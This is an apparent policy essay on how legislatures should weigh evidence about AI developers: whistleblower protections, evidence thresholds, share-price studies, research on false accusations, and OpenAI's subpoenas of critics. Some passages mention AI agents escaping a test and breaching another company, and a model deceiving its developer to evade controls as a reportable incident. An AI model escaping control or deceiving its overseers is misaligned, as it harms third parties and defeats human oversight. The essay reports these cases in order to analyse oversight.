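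Several senators went further than this. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz called the alarm "nearly universal". The original story quoted no survey, and it described a disagreement among insiders, some of whom thought the problem was fixable while others wanted training to stop. Senator Mark Kelly was closer to the evidence when he said that people inside the companies were "sounding the alarm" and called for independent examiners there. Examiners could find out whether the unnamed employees were right. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, which might be justified on other grounds but needs more support than this story provides.

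Companies also find it hard to answer people they cannot identify. When another Axios story that week described views inside Anthropic about giving up some human autonomy to AI, Amodei was able to deny that he held the view in question because the claim had become one about him. A company can answer "many employees" in a similar way only by publishing records or letting staff speak.

### Can employees speak safely?

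An employee who brings evidence to a legislature may lose their job for it, and US law protects them only in some cases.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the main whistleblower law written for AI. It forbids developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting concerns, or making them sign contracts that prevent reporting. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. That broadly means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide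 an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The act covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Hubinger would probably qualify, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have. The act does not protect posts on X or conversations with reporters, which is how most of the accusations in autumn 2026 reached Congress. A congressional committee might count as a "federal authority", but the act does not specify this. An older California law covers employees generally and expressly protects testimony at a public body's hearing, but only about suspected violations of law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

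The act may not cover broken promises either. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says the company uses a separate framework to comply with SB 53. An employee who revealed that the company had broken a promise found only in the voluntary policy would not automatically be reporting a violation, unless the company had also misled the public about a catastrophic risk.

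The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of these gaps. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report serious AI dangers or security weaknesses to regulators, to Congress or inside their company, even if no law had been broken. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later sue, and employees could not sign those rights away in an employment contract. The bill does not appear to have become law, and campaigners were still asking Congress for whistleblower protection in mid-September 2026. If it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

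Until then, Anthropic's share sale may have helped its staff more than Congress has. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who tell Congress, a federal agency or a supervisor about suspected fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic employee with proof that the company had deceived investors about safety now has federal protection that Coxon lacked in September. OpenAI's staff would get the same protection if their company listed its shares.

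Confidentiality agreements can keep people quiet even where the law is on their side. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who testified at Hawley's hearing in 2026, was one of those who refused to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI dropped them. Because of agreements like these, a committee that hears no complaints from former staff cannot tell whether they were content or had promised not to criticise the company.

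Federal law limits contracts that restrict what insiders can disclose. Companies may not use them to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official, solely to report a suspected crime or other breach of law, is immune from liability for revealing it. A private contract is also not a recognised excuse for defying a congressional subpoena, so a willing witness who has signed one can ask the committee for a "friendly" subpoena and then tell the company they had no choice.

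## How much evidence is enough to inquire, to accuse and to legislate?

Suppose an engineer tells a committee in private that her managers restarted a test after learning that its agents were escaping, but she has no documents to prove it. The committee could confidentially ask the company for its records, repeat her charge at a televised hearing, or write a law that makes companies stop such tests. These steps need different amounts of evidence because they do different amounts of damage if she is wrong. In public arguments about AI, people often ignore this difference and ask only whether there is enough evidence to "act".

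### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe arises because AI changes faster than evidence about its risks emerges. Lawmakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures and then find them hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Rules based on computing power show how early action can go wrong. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer, so a dangerous model could fall below the legal threshold.

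The 2025 edition of the same review, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, described the dilemma slightly differently. It warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", whereas the 2026 edition warns of policies that are "ineffective or even harmful". It makes no policy recommendations, so governments are left to decide which mistake would be worse.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at the AI developer Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. But it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. It proposes sorting the risks, working on some now, and deferring others until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. This is sensible if safety research keeps pace with the models, as the paper assumes it will.

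### Should the first rules produce evidence?

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and wrote that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding evidence before legislating can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to publish, so the existing evidence is skewed. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the chatbot but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers, because the documents could help someone who sues them. A clean record can also mislead,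 as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They argue that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully met one, by having a government AI institute, and had partial proposals for two more.

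Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but an argument isn't wrong because a tobacco company misused it. They also criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, five of whom had not disclosed ties to industry. Readers should have known about those ties. But the two groups disagree less about what to do than this criticism suggests, since the article asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy", and Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify delaying substantive rules.

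After his veto, Newsom commissioned the California report, and Bommasani became one of its two lead writers. The report counts simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. But physicists have a precise theory of nuclear explosions, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI model will behave. The report's more useful advice is to adopt rules that generate evidence and to ask about marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

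A stricter approach is the precautionary principle, which *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, describes as shifting the burden of proof to the people promoting a technology. They would have to show that its benefits justify its spread. A legislature might reasonably apply this standard to a new product, but it would be unfair to apply it to a person by assuming that an executive had ignored a warning until she proved that she had not.

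### The case for waiting

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) makes the best case against early legislation. It argues that lawmakers are far more likely to do harm by rushing than by waiting, because statutes are hard to undo. Companies reorganise around a new law, and the people who earn a living from compliance want the law to stay. A large state can also spread its mistakes. California's fire-safety rule for furniture in effect became a national standard, and people understood only later that the flame retardants in their sofas might be toxic.

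They add that a government without the staff to check audits and disclosures gets only the appearance of oversight. An environmental impact statement, which federal law requires for many projects, can cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and we have little information about whether these statements are worth the cost.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, found that even disclosure rules, which are among the mildest, can fail. US regulators gave up random checks of food labels, and Congress's auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. When federal agencies had to list their uses of AI, at most half of those known to use it published a list. Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial recognition system, which would have wrongly reassured anyone reading its list.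 Casper and colleagues call the risk of extra paperwork from registering models "practically negligible". They may be right about the paperwork, but they overlook this kind of false assurance.

Early evidence of danger can also be weak. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic and received alarming suggestions. The result contributed to calls for restrictions on AI models. Guha and colleagues then found similar suggestions by browsing Wikipedia. Their comparison was a good test of the exercise's findings, but it revealed little about what later models could do. By June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues could cite an OpenAI model that outperformed 94% of expert virologists. A legislator who had relied only on the Wikipedia comparison would have missed this change.

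Dickinson and Frazier would leave most problems to the courts, where lawsuits bring out facts as cases arise. They would allow narrow, temporary laws where a risk is truly new. But a lawsuit requires someone who has been harmed, knows who caused the harm, and is able to sue. If an agent escapes inside a developer's own network and does no damage outside, there is no obvious plaintiff. Their argument also assumes that a legislature can correct the results of waiting, which is true of many harms but not of the worst ones. It gives a committee no reason to avoid asking questions, since a request for documents, unlike a law, does not outlast the inquiry.

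### A threshold for each step

A simple rule shows why one standard of evidence cannot serve every step. Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Let C be the cost of taking a step if the claim turns out to be false, and L the loss from not taking it if the claim turns out to be true. Taking the step has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and not taking it has an expected cost of p × L. The step is worth taking when

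p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

Only the ratio of C to L matters, not the units. Suppose a confidential request for documents does 1 unit of harm if the claim is false, mostly by taking up lawyers' and engineers' time, and missing a true problem does 20. The threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A public accusation might do 30 units of harm if it is false, because it damages people who did nothing wrong. If L is still 20, the threshold is 30/50, or 60%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real harms.

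Suppose that before the engineer speaks, the committee thinks there is a 10% chance that managers knowingly restarted the test. Her claim should raise that figure by an amount that depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that she would make the statement if it were true divided by the probability that she would make it if it were false. If the ratio is 3, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. An independent reviewer then finds messages in the logs that support her. If such a finding is ten times more probable when the claim is true, the odds rise to 30:9, or about 77%.

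| Evidence so far | Probability | Confidential request (threshold 5%) | Public accusation (threshold 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 10% | Justified | Not justified |
| The engineer's claim | 25% | Justified | Not justified |
| Her claim and an independent log review | 77% | Justified | Justified |

The committee could have asked for records before the engineer said anything. Her claim gives it a reason to ask for more records, and perhaps to interview her managers in private. Only the log review justifies an accusation, and even then the accusation has nearly a one in four chance of being false. The chair should therefore present it as an allegation, with its evidence attached.

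If the committee had required a 60% chance of guilt before every step, it would have stopped at 25% and never seen the logs. If it had required only 5%, it would have accused the managers at the start, when there was a 90% chance that they were innocent. By this reasoning, Senator Hawley's request for OpenAI's internal messages was easy to justify, but he should have waited to see them before making his charge of recklessness.

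### What courts require

American law also requires more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Judges rarely put numbers on these standards, and the Supreme Court has said that probable cause cannot be reduced to a percentage, so the figures in the table are rough.

| Standard of proof | Typical use | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | No agreed figure, but well below 50% |
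| Probable cause | An arrest or a search warrant | No agreed figure |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil lawsuits | Just over 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital | Often put at about 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | Often put at 90% or more |

In 1970 Justice John Marshall Harlan used much the same reasoning as the formula to explain why civil and criminal cases have different standards of proof. In an ordinary lawsuit, a mistaken verdict for one side is generally no worse than a mistaken verdict for the other, so C equals L and the threshold is 50%. In a criminal case, convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we apply his ratio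 by setting C to 10 and L to 1, the threshold is about 91%.

Investigators need much less evidence. The Supreme Court held in 1950 that a federal agency may demand a company's records merely because it suspects the company is breaking the law, or "just because it wants assurance that it is not".

Congress has no general standard of proof for oversight hearings, but the House applies increasingly strict standards when its own members are accused of misconduct. The office that screens complaints needs a "reasonable basis" to open a preliminary review and "probable cause" to go further. If a case reaches a formal hearing of the Ethics Committee, the committee's lawyers must prove the charge by clear and convincing evidence. An AI executive whom a House committee accuses of recklessness has no such protection. This is partly because the House can punish its members, but a false accusation can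 also hurt someone whom Congress cannot punish.

### Where the arithmetic can mislead

People will disagree about how much harm each action does. A company might argue that the harm from a document request is 5, not 1, because it takes engineers away from safety work. The threshold would then be 20%, which the engineer's claim would still pass. The case for an accusation is more sensitive to these estimates. If the harm from a false accusation were 100, the threshold would be 83%, and even the log review would not be enough.

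The starting figure of 10% is also a guess, but good evidence makes it matter less. After the engineer's claim and the log review, a member who began at 5% would reach 61%, and one who began at 20% would reach 88%.

Counting the same evidence twice is a worse mistake. Suppose three engineers make the same claim, and the committee treats each as a separate source with a ratio of 3. Its estimate would rise from 10% to 75%, enough for an accusation. If two of them had only heard the story from the first, the estimate should rise only to about 25%. A log review can also be less independent than it looks. If the company chose which logs to show, the ratio might be 2 instead of 10, and the probability would be 40%. The outside reports on the Hugging Face breach deserve somewhat less weight for the same reason, because they relied on OpenAI's data.

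Some critics reject this sort of calculation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car crashes, and a poker player can calculate the chance of a card, but nobody has comparable data or an exact model for AI disasters. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

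Experts also have no established way to settle such differences. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts AI with climate science, where an international panel debates the evidence and reports its uncertainty in standard terms tied to ranges of probability. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, do the same for AI.

These objections are strong when the question is whether AI will kill everyone. They are weaker when a committee wants to know whether managers read a warning before they restarted a test, because that question is about the past and the committee may be able to answer it from the company's records. Members who disagree about the probability that AI will kill everyone could also agree in advance on which findings in the logs would lead to a public hearing.

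L, the loss from not taking a particular step, should include only the harm that step would prevent. If a committee counted the whole catastrophe and set L at a million, the threshold for a public accusation would fall to about 0.003%, and the committee could justify accusing almost anyone. If a confidential request would bring out the same facts, the accusation prevents very little extra harm.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a severe risk because it is improbable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that countries have a duty to regulate AI, quotes critics who want to postpone such rules until "regulators would enjoy greater knowledge". But regulators will not learn much by waiting unless someone collects the information. Narayanan and Kapoor make a better case for caution, arguing that restrictions could increase the danger. If only a few companies are allowed to build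 powerful models, for example, many services will depend on the same ones and share their flaws.

### Evidence for a law

A law and an accusation usually depend on different claims. For a law, p is the probability that the problem is real and the rule would reduce it, whether or not any particular manager was reckless.

Laws also differ greatly in cost. If L stays at 20, and an unnecessary reporting duty costs 4 while an unnecessary and permanent licensing system costs 60, the thresholds are 17% and 75%. Casper and colleagues mostly have the first kind of law in mind, and Dickinson and Frazier the second, which explains much of their disagreement, including over computing-power thresholds. Dickinson and Frazier object that such a threshold will soon cover many more models than legislators intended. Casper and colleagues reply in effect that this hardly matters if the companies covered by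 mistake only have to fill in forms.

Legislators can reduce the harm from being wrong. Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, and sunrise clauses, which delay a law until an agency can enforce it. If a sunset clause cut the harm from a mistaken licensing law from 60 to 20, the threshold would fall from 75% to 50%. But a sunrise clause could postpone a law indefinitely if the agency has no money for staff. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful AI and so cannot wait until it exists.

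Bills can also limit the damage by letting companies choose their own safeguards, barring private lawsuits and capping penalties. SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act do all three, according to a defence of both in Lawfare, a site on law and national security.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say a measure should need stronger justification if it has any of three features: it responds to expected harm instead of demonstrated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible, or it bypasses the normal process of government. An ordinary statute requiring a developer to report that its agents had broken into another company would have none of these features. A ban on releasing powerful models, in case criminals misuse them, would have at least the first two.

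Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, and Casper and colleagues worry that evidence of one could arrive too late. Both arguments lead to transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Legislators therefore have a good reason to start with these measures, provided that someone checks what companies report.

But a reporting law can itself require too much evidence. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the EU act's definition of a "serious incident" covers outcomes such as death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so many cyberattacks would not count. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

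California's SB 53 has a similar gap. LawAI points out that three of its four kinds of reportable incident require physical harm to have already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer decides whether it does. LawAI recommends that developers instead report observable events, such as a model getting past its controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. The state would then learn of these events without relying on the developer's judgment of how dangerous they were.

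## What does a public accusation cost before there are findings?

The more harm a false accusation would do, the surer a committee should be before it accuses a developer in public. Nobody has measured that harm for AI companies. But economists have measured what happens to share prices when Congress questions a company or a regulator punishes one, and psychologists have measured what people think of someone after an accusation is discredited. Speaking out can also harm the accuser.

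### How economists read a share price

An event study estimates how much one piece of news moved a share's price. The researcher first uses ordinary trading days, often about a year of them, to work out how the share usually moves with the market. The "abnormal return" is the share's actual return on the day of the news minus the return this pattern predicts.

Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% the market moves. On the day of a hearing the market falls 1%, so we would expect the shares to fall 1.2%, but they fall 3%. The abnormal return is −3% − (−1.2%) = −1.8%. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $900 million.

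The hearing may not have caused the 1.8% gap. If the shares typically stray about 2% from the prediction on a quiet day, a gap that size is unremarkable. Researchers therefore average many events. With 100 unrelated hearings, the noise in the average shrinks to 2% ÷ √100, or 0.2%, and an average of −1.8% would be hard to attribute to chance. Even then, the textbook chapter *Event Studies* cautions that an abnormal return only describes what happened. Other news may have come out at the same time. The method also misses whatever investors already knew, so if a committee announces a hearing two weeks ahead, most of the reaction may come on the day it is announced.

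Researchers calculate the reputational penalty by subtracting the costs they can identify from the total loss. If investors expect $600 million of the $900 million to go on fines, damages and repairs, the remaining $300 million is the penalty. It represents the profits the company will lose because customers, suppliers and lenders no longer want to deal with it on the old terms. Because the penalty is a remainder, it also includes any errors in the other estimates and, after a hearing, any losses from investors' fear of a new law.

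### Hearings and hostile tweets

Studies of congressional hearings disagree even about whether share prices rise or fall. Ridge, Ingram and colleagues found positive abnormal returns when large companies testified (*Market reactions to non-market strategy*, 2019). They studied 622 testimonies by representatives of Fortune 500 companies between 2004 and 2014, according to Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019). Investors responded more favourably if the witness was senior, spoke for longer, or appeared before a committee with jurisdiction over the company's industry.

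Ridge and colleagues think that investors treat an invitation to testify as a sign of political influence, since companies compete for these invitations. A hostile tone from members increased the benefit of sending a senior witness, perhaps because investors who looked into a heated hearing often came away reassured that the company would cope.

*A source of new information?* found the opposite for 99 listed companies whose representatives testified at 117 hearings on business regulation between 2000 and 2005. Their shares fell on average, and the fall was largest for politically sensitive companies and after Senate hearings. The estimated fall was 1.6% for companies that met all the conditions that made it worse. The paper is right to treat this as an upper bound, because picking out the worst conditions after seeing the results tends to exaggerate an effect.

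The two studies' samples cover different periods, kinds of company and kinds of hearing, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Neither study separates accusations from other reasons for a hearing. Committees often invite companies to discuss how a bill would affect them, and a retailer answering questions about an online sales tax is not in OpenAI's position. Both studies also cover only companies that appeared, so they don't show how investors would have reacted to Sam Altman's absence in September.

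Criticism from individual members is easier to pin to an exact time. Bianchi, Gomez Cram and Kung (2021), in *Using Social Media to Identify the Effects of Congressional Viewpoints*, collected 11,602 tweets in which members of Congress gave an opinion about one of 454 companies. They scored each tweet's tone by counting positive and negative words, then compared the share price a minute before the tweet with the price five minutes after, controlling for other news about the company and the economy. After the most critical tenth of tweets, prices fell by an average of about 0.06% within minutes and 0.08% within an hour and a half, and they did not recover over the next few days.

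For a company worth $100 billion, 0.08% is about $80 million. However, Bianchi and colleagues trace most of the effect to tweets with news about future legislation. The effect was also stronger around committee meetings, especially when a committee member wrote the tweet. Investors seem to have been reacting more to the prospect of a law than to the company's guilt, so the drop in share price isn't clearly a cost of the accusation. A good law would also lower the share price of a company that had been leaving other people to pay for its mistakes.

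### Who was hurt

Research on proven or penalised misconduct gives clearer results, and the reputational penalty depends heavily on who was hurt. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental rules lost significant market value, but the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, so almost none of the loss could be attributed to reputation.

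Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated that analysis and confirmed its result. In more recent data, the falls were smaller and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* looked at 73 incidents at power and oil companies that the *Wall Street Journal* reported between 1970 and 1992. It found no significant market response overall and concluded that the market punishes companies only when they harm their customers or suppliers.

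Karpoff found a very different result for companies that falsify their accounts, which deceives their own investors. About a quarter of the market value they lose comes from the share price correcting for the false profits, and about 9% is expected legal penalties. The other two-thirds is lost reputation, more than seven times the legal penalties.

The usual explanation is self-interest. Investors who can't trust a company's accounts demand a higher return, and customers hurt by a product buy another one. Someone living beside a polluted river may suffer far more but has no contract with the polluter to cancel, so courts and regulators have to make the company pay for that sort of harm.

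AI safety failures include both kinds. The predictions in the last column follow from research on other industries, and nobody has tested them on AI developers.

| Failure | Who is hurt | Likely reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives its users dangerous medical advice | Customers | Large |
| A developer deceives shareholders about its safeguards | Investors | Large |
| Spies use a developer's agent to attack other organisations | Third parties | Small |
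| A developer's agents escape from a test and attack another company | Third parties, at least at first | Small, unless customers fear for their own systems |

The Hugging Face breach belongs in the last row. A bank that runs OpenAI's agents on its own network could reasonably wonder whether they might stray there too, even though Hugging Face was not attacked as a customer of OpenAI. OpenAI's statement that the breach did not affect its customer data is therefore commercially important, but it still rests on the company's word, so a committee has good reason to check it.

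If the market barely punishes companies for harming outsiders, bad publicity will do little to make developers careful about outsiders, which strengthens the case for legal liability. A false accusation of harming outsiders may then also cost a company less than a false accusation of cheating its customers. But the companies in these studies had mostly done something wrong, so their losses are a poor guide to what happens to a company that a committee accuses and the evidence later clears.

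### What people believe after a correction

The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested the effect of unfounded accusations in *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), in which people read newspaper headlines about political candidates. A headline that only asked whether a candidate had done something disreputable hurt readers' impression of him almost as much as one that asserted it. Even a headline denying the charge left a worse impression than a neutral one.

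*Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) suggests that listeners treat a loaded question as evidence because they assume nobody would ask it without some grounds. Senator Richard Blumenthal put his main allegations to OpenAI as questions. Doing so was fairer than asserting them, but on this evidence it may not have protected the company's reputation very much.

Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Displacing misinformation about events*, tested whether evidence can repair the damage. In October 2012, 1,000 Americans read short news items about a fictional Alaska state senator who had suddenly resigned. The control group read only that he had resigned. A second group also read hints that he was leaving because of a bribery investigation. A third read the hints and then his denial, backed by a letter in which prosecutors said they were not investigating him. The last group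 read all of this and also learned that he was leaving to run a university. The table gives each group's difference from the control group.

| What people read | Opinion of him (6-point scale) | Belief that he had broken the law (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | −0.58 | +0.78 |
| Hints and a documented denial | −0.39 | +0.55 |
| Hints, a documented denial and another explanation | about +0.1 | about +0.1 |

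A letter from prosecutors is about the best evidence an accused politician could hope for, but it repaired only around a third of the damage. The other explanation repaired nearly all of it, and the small differences left in the last row could easily be chance. The prestige of the new job may explain some of the recovery in people's opinion of him, but not why they stopped thinking he was a criminal. The last group still thought, on average, that it was "somewhat likely" he had resigned because of an investigation.

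*Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) used 27 fictional candidates and two samples of about 440 and 520 people. Participants saw a social media post accusing a candidate of misconduct, then one in which a reputable news source refuted the accusation and explained how the mistake or lie had come about. They still rated these candidates about half a standard deviation lower than candidates who had not been accused, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. Two days later the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

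Immediately after reading a refutation, people marked a candidate down only about a quarter as much as they did when the accusation went unanswered. After two days, both refuted and unanswered accusations did less harm, and a refuted accusation did about two-fifths as much harm as an unanswered one. Forgetting the refutation does not seem to be the main reason for the remaining harm. People remembered accusations better than refutations after two days, but they gave lower ratings even when they remembered both.

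Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, got a similar result in three experiments, even when the correction came immediately. Her 2014 dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes*, describes two ways this can happen. The accusation may leave a stronger feeling than the correction does, or people may accept that the claim was false but reason that other bad things about the person are now more likely to be true. This second kind of echo is more common when the accusation fits their politics.

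Other experiments have found little or no lasting harm. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked people to form an impression of a man called John from 27 statements. One statement might be that John had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and a later one withdrew it. The retraction wiped out the harm in two of the three experiments, but some of it lasted in the third. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on what people already believe about the sort of person accused. They point out that in Thorson's study, a false accusation that a candidate had taken a felon's money had a lasting effect only among supporters of the other party.

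None of these experiments involved an AI developer or any other company. They used invented people whom nobody had an opinion about beforehand, and the longest delay I have described was two days. If prior beliefs matter, people who already distrust AI companies would be slower to accept that one was innocent. Television and clips also repeat an accusation made at a hearing many times, while the correction may appear once, in a technical report.

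A correction works best when it supplies another cause for what happened. Suppose members hint that managers restarted OpenAI's tests in July to meet a launch date, when the managers had believed their repairs had worked. The repair records would help the company more than a flat denial. But a developer may need weeks to find out what happened. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August, so anyone who accused it between those dates did so when it was least able to offer a full explanation.

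Vague accusations may be the hardest to correct. *Why Does Misinformation Persist?* (Reynolds, 2020) describes research suggesting that people are slower to give up a falsehood when it was implied than when it was stated. A chair who makes an allegation should therefore state it outright.

Developers' assurances can also backfire. In three experiments, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013) found that people thought less of a politician after learning that good news about the politician was false than if they had never heard the news. If the same is true of companies, a developer that exaggerates its safeguards risks a worse reputation than if it had kept quiet.

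Some of the harm from a public accusation can remain even after a successful correction. Nyhan and Reifler recall Shirley Sherrod, an official whom the US Department of Agriculture asked to resign because of a misleading video clip. The White House apologised, but she had already lost her job.

### What accusers pay

In two further experiments in her dissertation, Thorson found that false claims also hurt the politicians who made them. But a false accusation can hurt the accuser only if someone shows that it was false, and in an AI dispute that may require records that only the developer has.

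Employees who make public accusations can lose their jobs. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and were publicly named, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. The figure relies on the employees' own accounts, and it covers serious cases that reached the press, so it is not the rate for everyone who complains at work. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for employees at AI developers.

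A company can't fire outside critics, but it can make legal demands of them. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode, an AI safety nonprofit, and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. The subpoenas sought evidence for a lawsuit and did not come from Congress. Encode supported California's SB 53, which became law that autumn.

Other critics also received subpoenas. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes how Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of a watchdog called the Midas Project, learned from his roommate that a man was at the door with legal documents. The Midas Project had produced a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. At least seven nonprofits said OpenAI had subpoenaed them, according to a summary by Particle News, and some of the demands covered their donors.

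OpenAI cited its legal fight with Elon Musk, who had challenged its plan to restructure. Encode had filed a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to uncover any conflicts of interest or ties to its competitors, and that sending a sheriff's deputy with the papers was standard procedure. The Decoder also reports that he denied OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only submitted comments on how the bill should fit with other standards.

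Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation. In his account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI also asked for his private communications about SB 53. Calvin said the documents it wanted about Musk did not exist.

The explanation is reasonable for part of what OpenAI did. Encode had taken a side in the lawsuit, so it was fair to ask whether Musk was funding it. It is less clear why the lawsuit required messages about a state bill, or subpoenas to six groups that had taken no part in the case. OpenAI does seem to have been sincerely suspicious of Musk. In April 2026 it asked two state attorneys general to investigate him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). But its suspicion is not evidence that the nonprofits were working with him, and Encode and the Midas Project both deny that he funded them.

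OpenAI's subpoenas harmed their recipients, whatever the company intended. Some groups reported that insurers had refused to cover them and that legal work had slowed them down, which is a particular problem for an organisation with one employee. The tactic also hurt OpenAI, since some of its own staff publicly questioned it.

A legislature should worry most about critics who see this happen and decide not to come forward. Calvin and Johnston's treatment is well known because they went public, but nobody knows how many critics have stayed silent, since someone who quietly drops a complaint leaves no trace.

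### What is known about AI developers

No published market, polling or customer data seem to isolate a hearing's effect on an AI developer in 2026, and such data would be difficult to produce. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares. Google's parent company and Meta do, but most of their revenue comes from advertising. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the day after a coalition declared the company unsafe, so there was no earlier market price to compare. When Axios reported Anthropic employees' fears on 24 November, the shares had traded for less than a week, which is far too short to establish how they normally move.

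Nvidia is a better candidate because its shares have traded for decades, and Jensen Huang's interview with two House committees and the release of the transcript both have clear dates. But Nvidia had reinstated him as chief executive only days before the incoming Speaker promised an investigation, so a researcher would struggle to separate the effects of these events.

The events of September overlap even more, since Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and three senators' letters to OpenAI came within three days. A poll that week might have found a fall in trust but could not have shown which event caused it. Pollsters could do better by showing a clip of the hearing to a random half of their sample and asking everyone the same questions, preferably repeating them a few weeks later. Sales records would be better still if they showed whether OpenAI's business customers cancelled or delayed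 contracts after 30 September more often than its rivals' customers did.

Even those records would need careful reading, because an accusation, like a developer's own warning, can advertise the product. Total sales would show only the net effect, so flat sales could mean that customers ignored the hearing, or that it drove away cautious customers and attracted others who wanted a powerful hacking tool.

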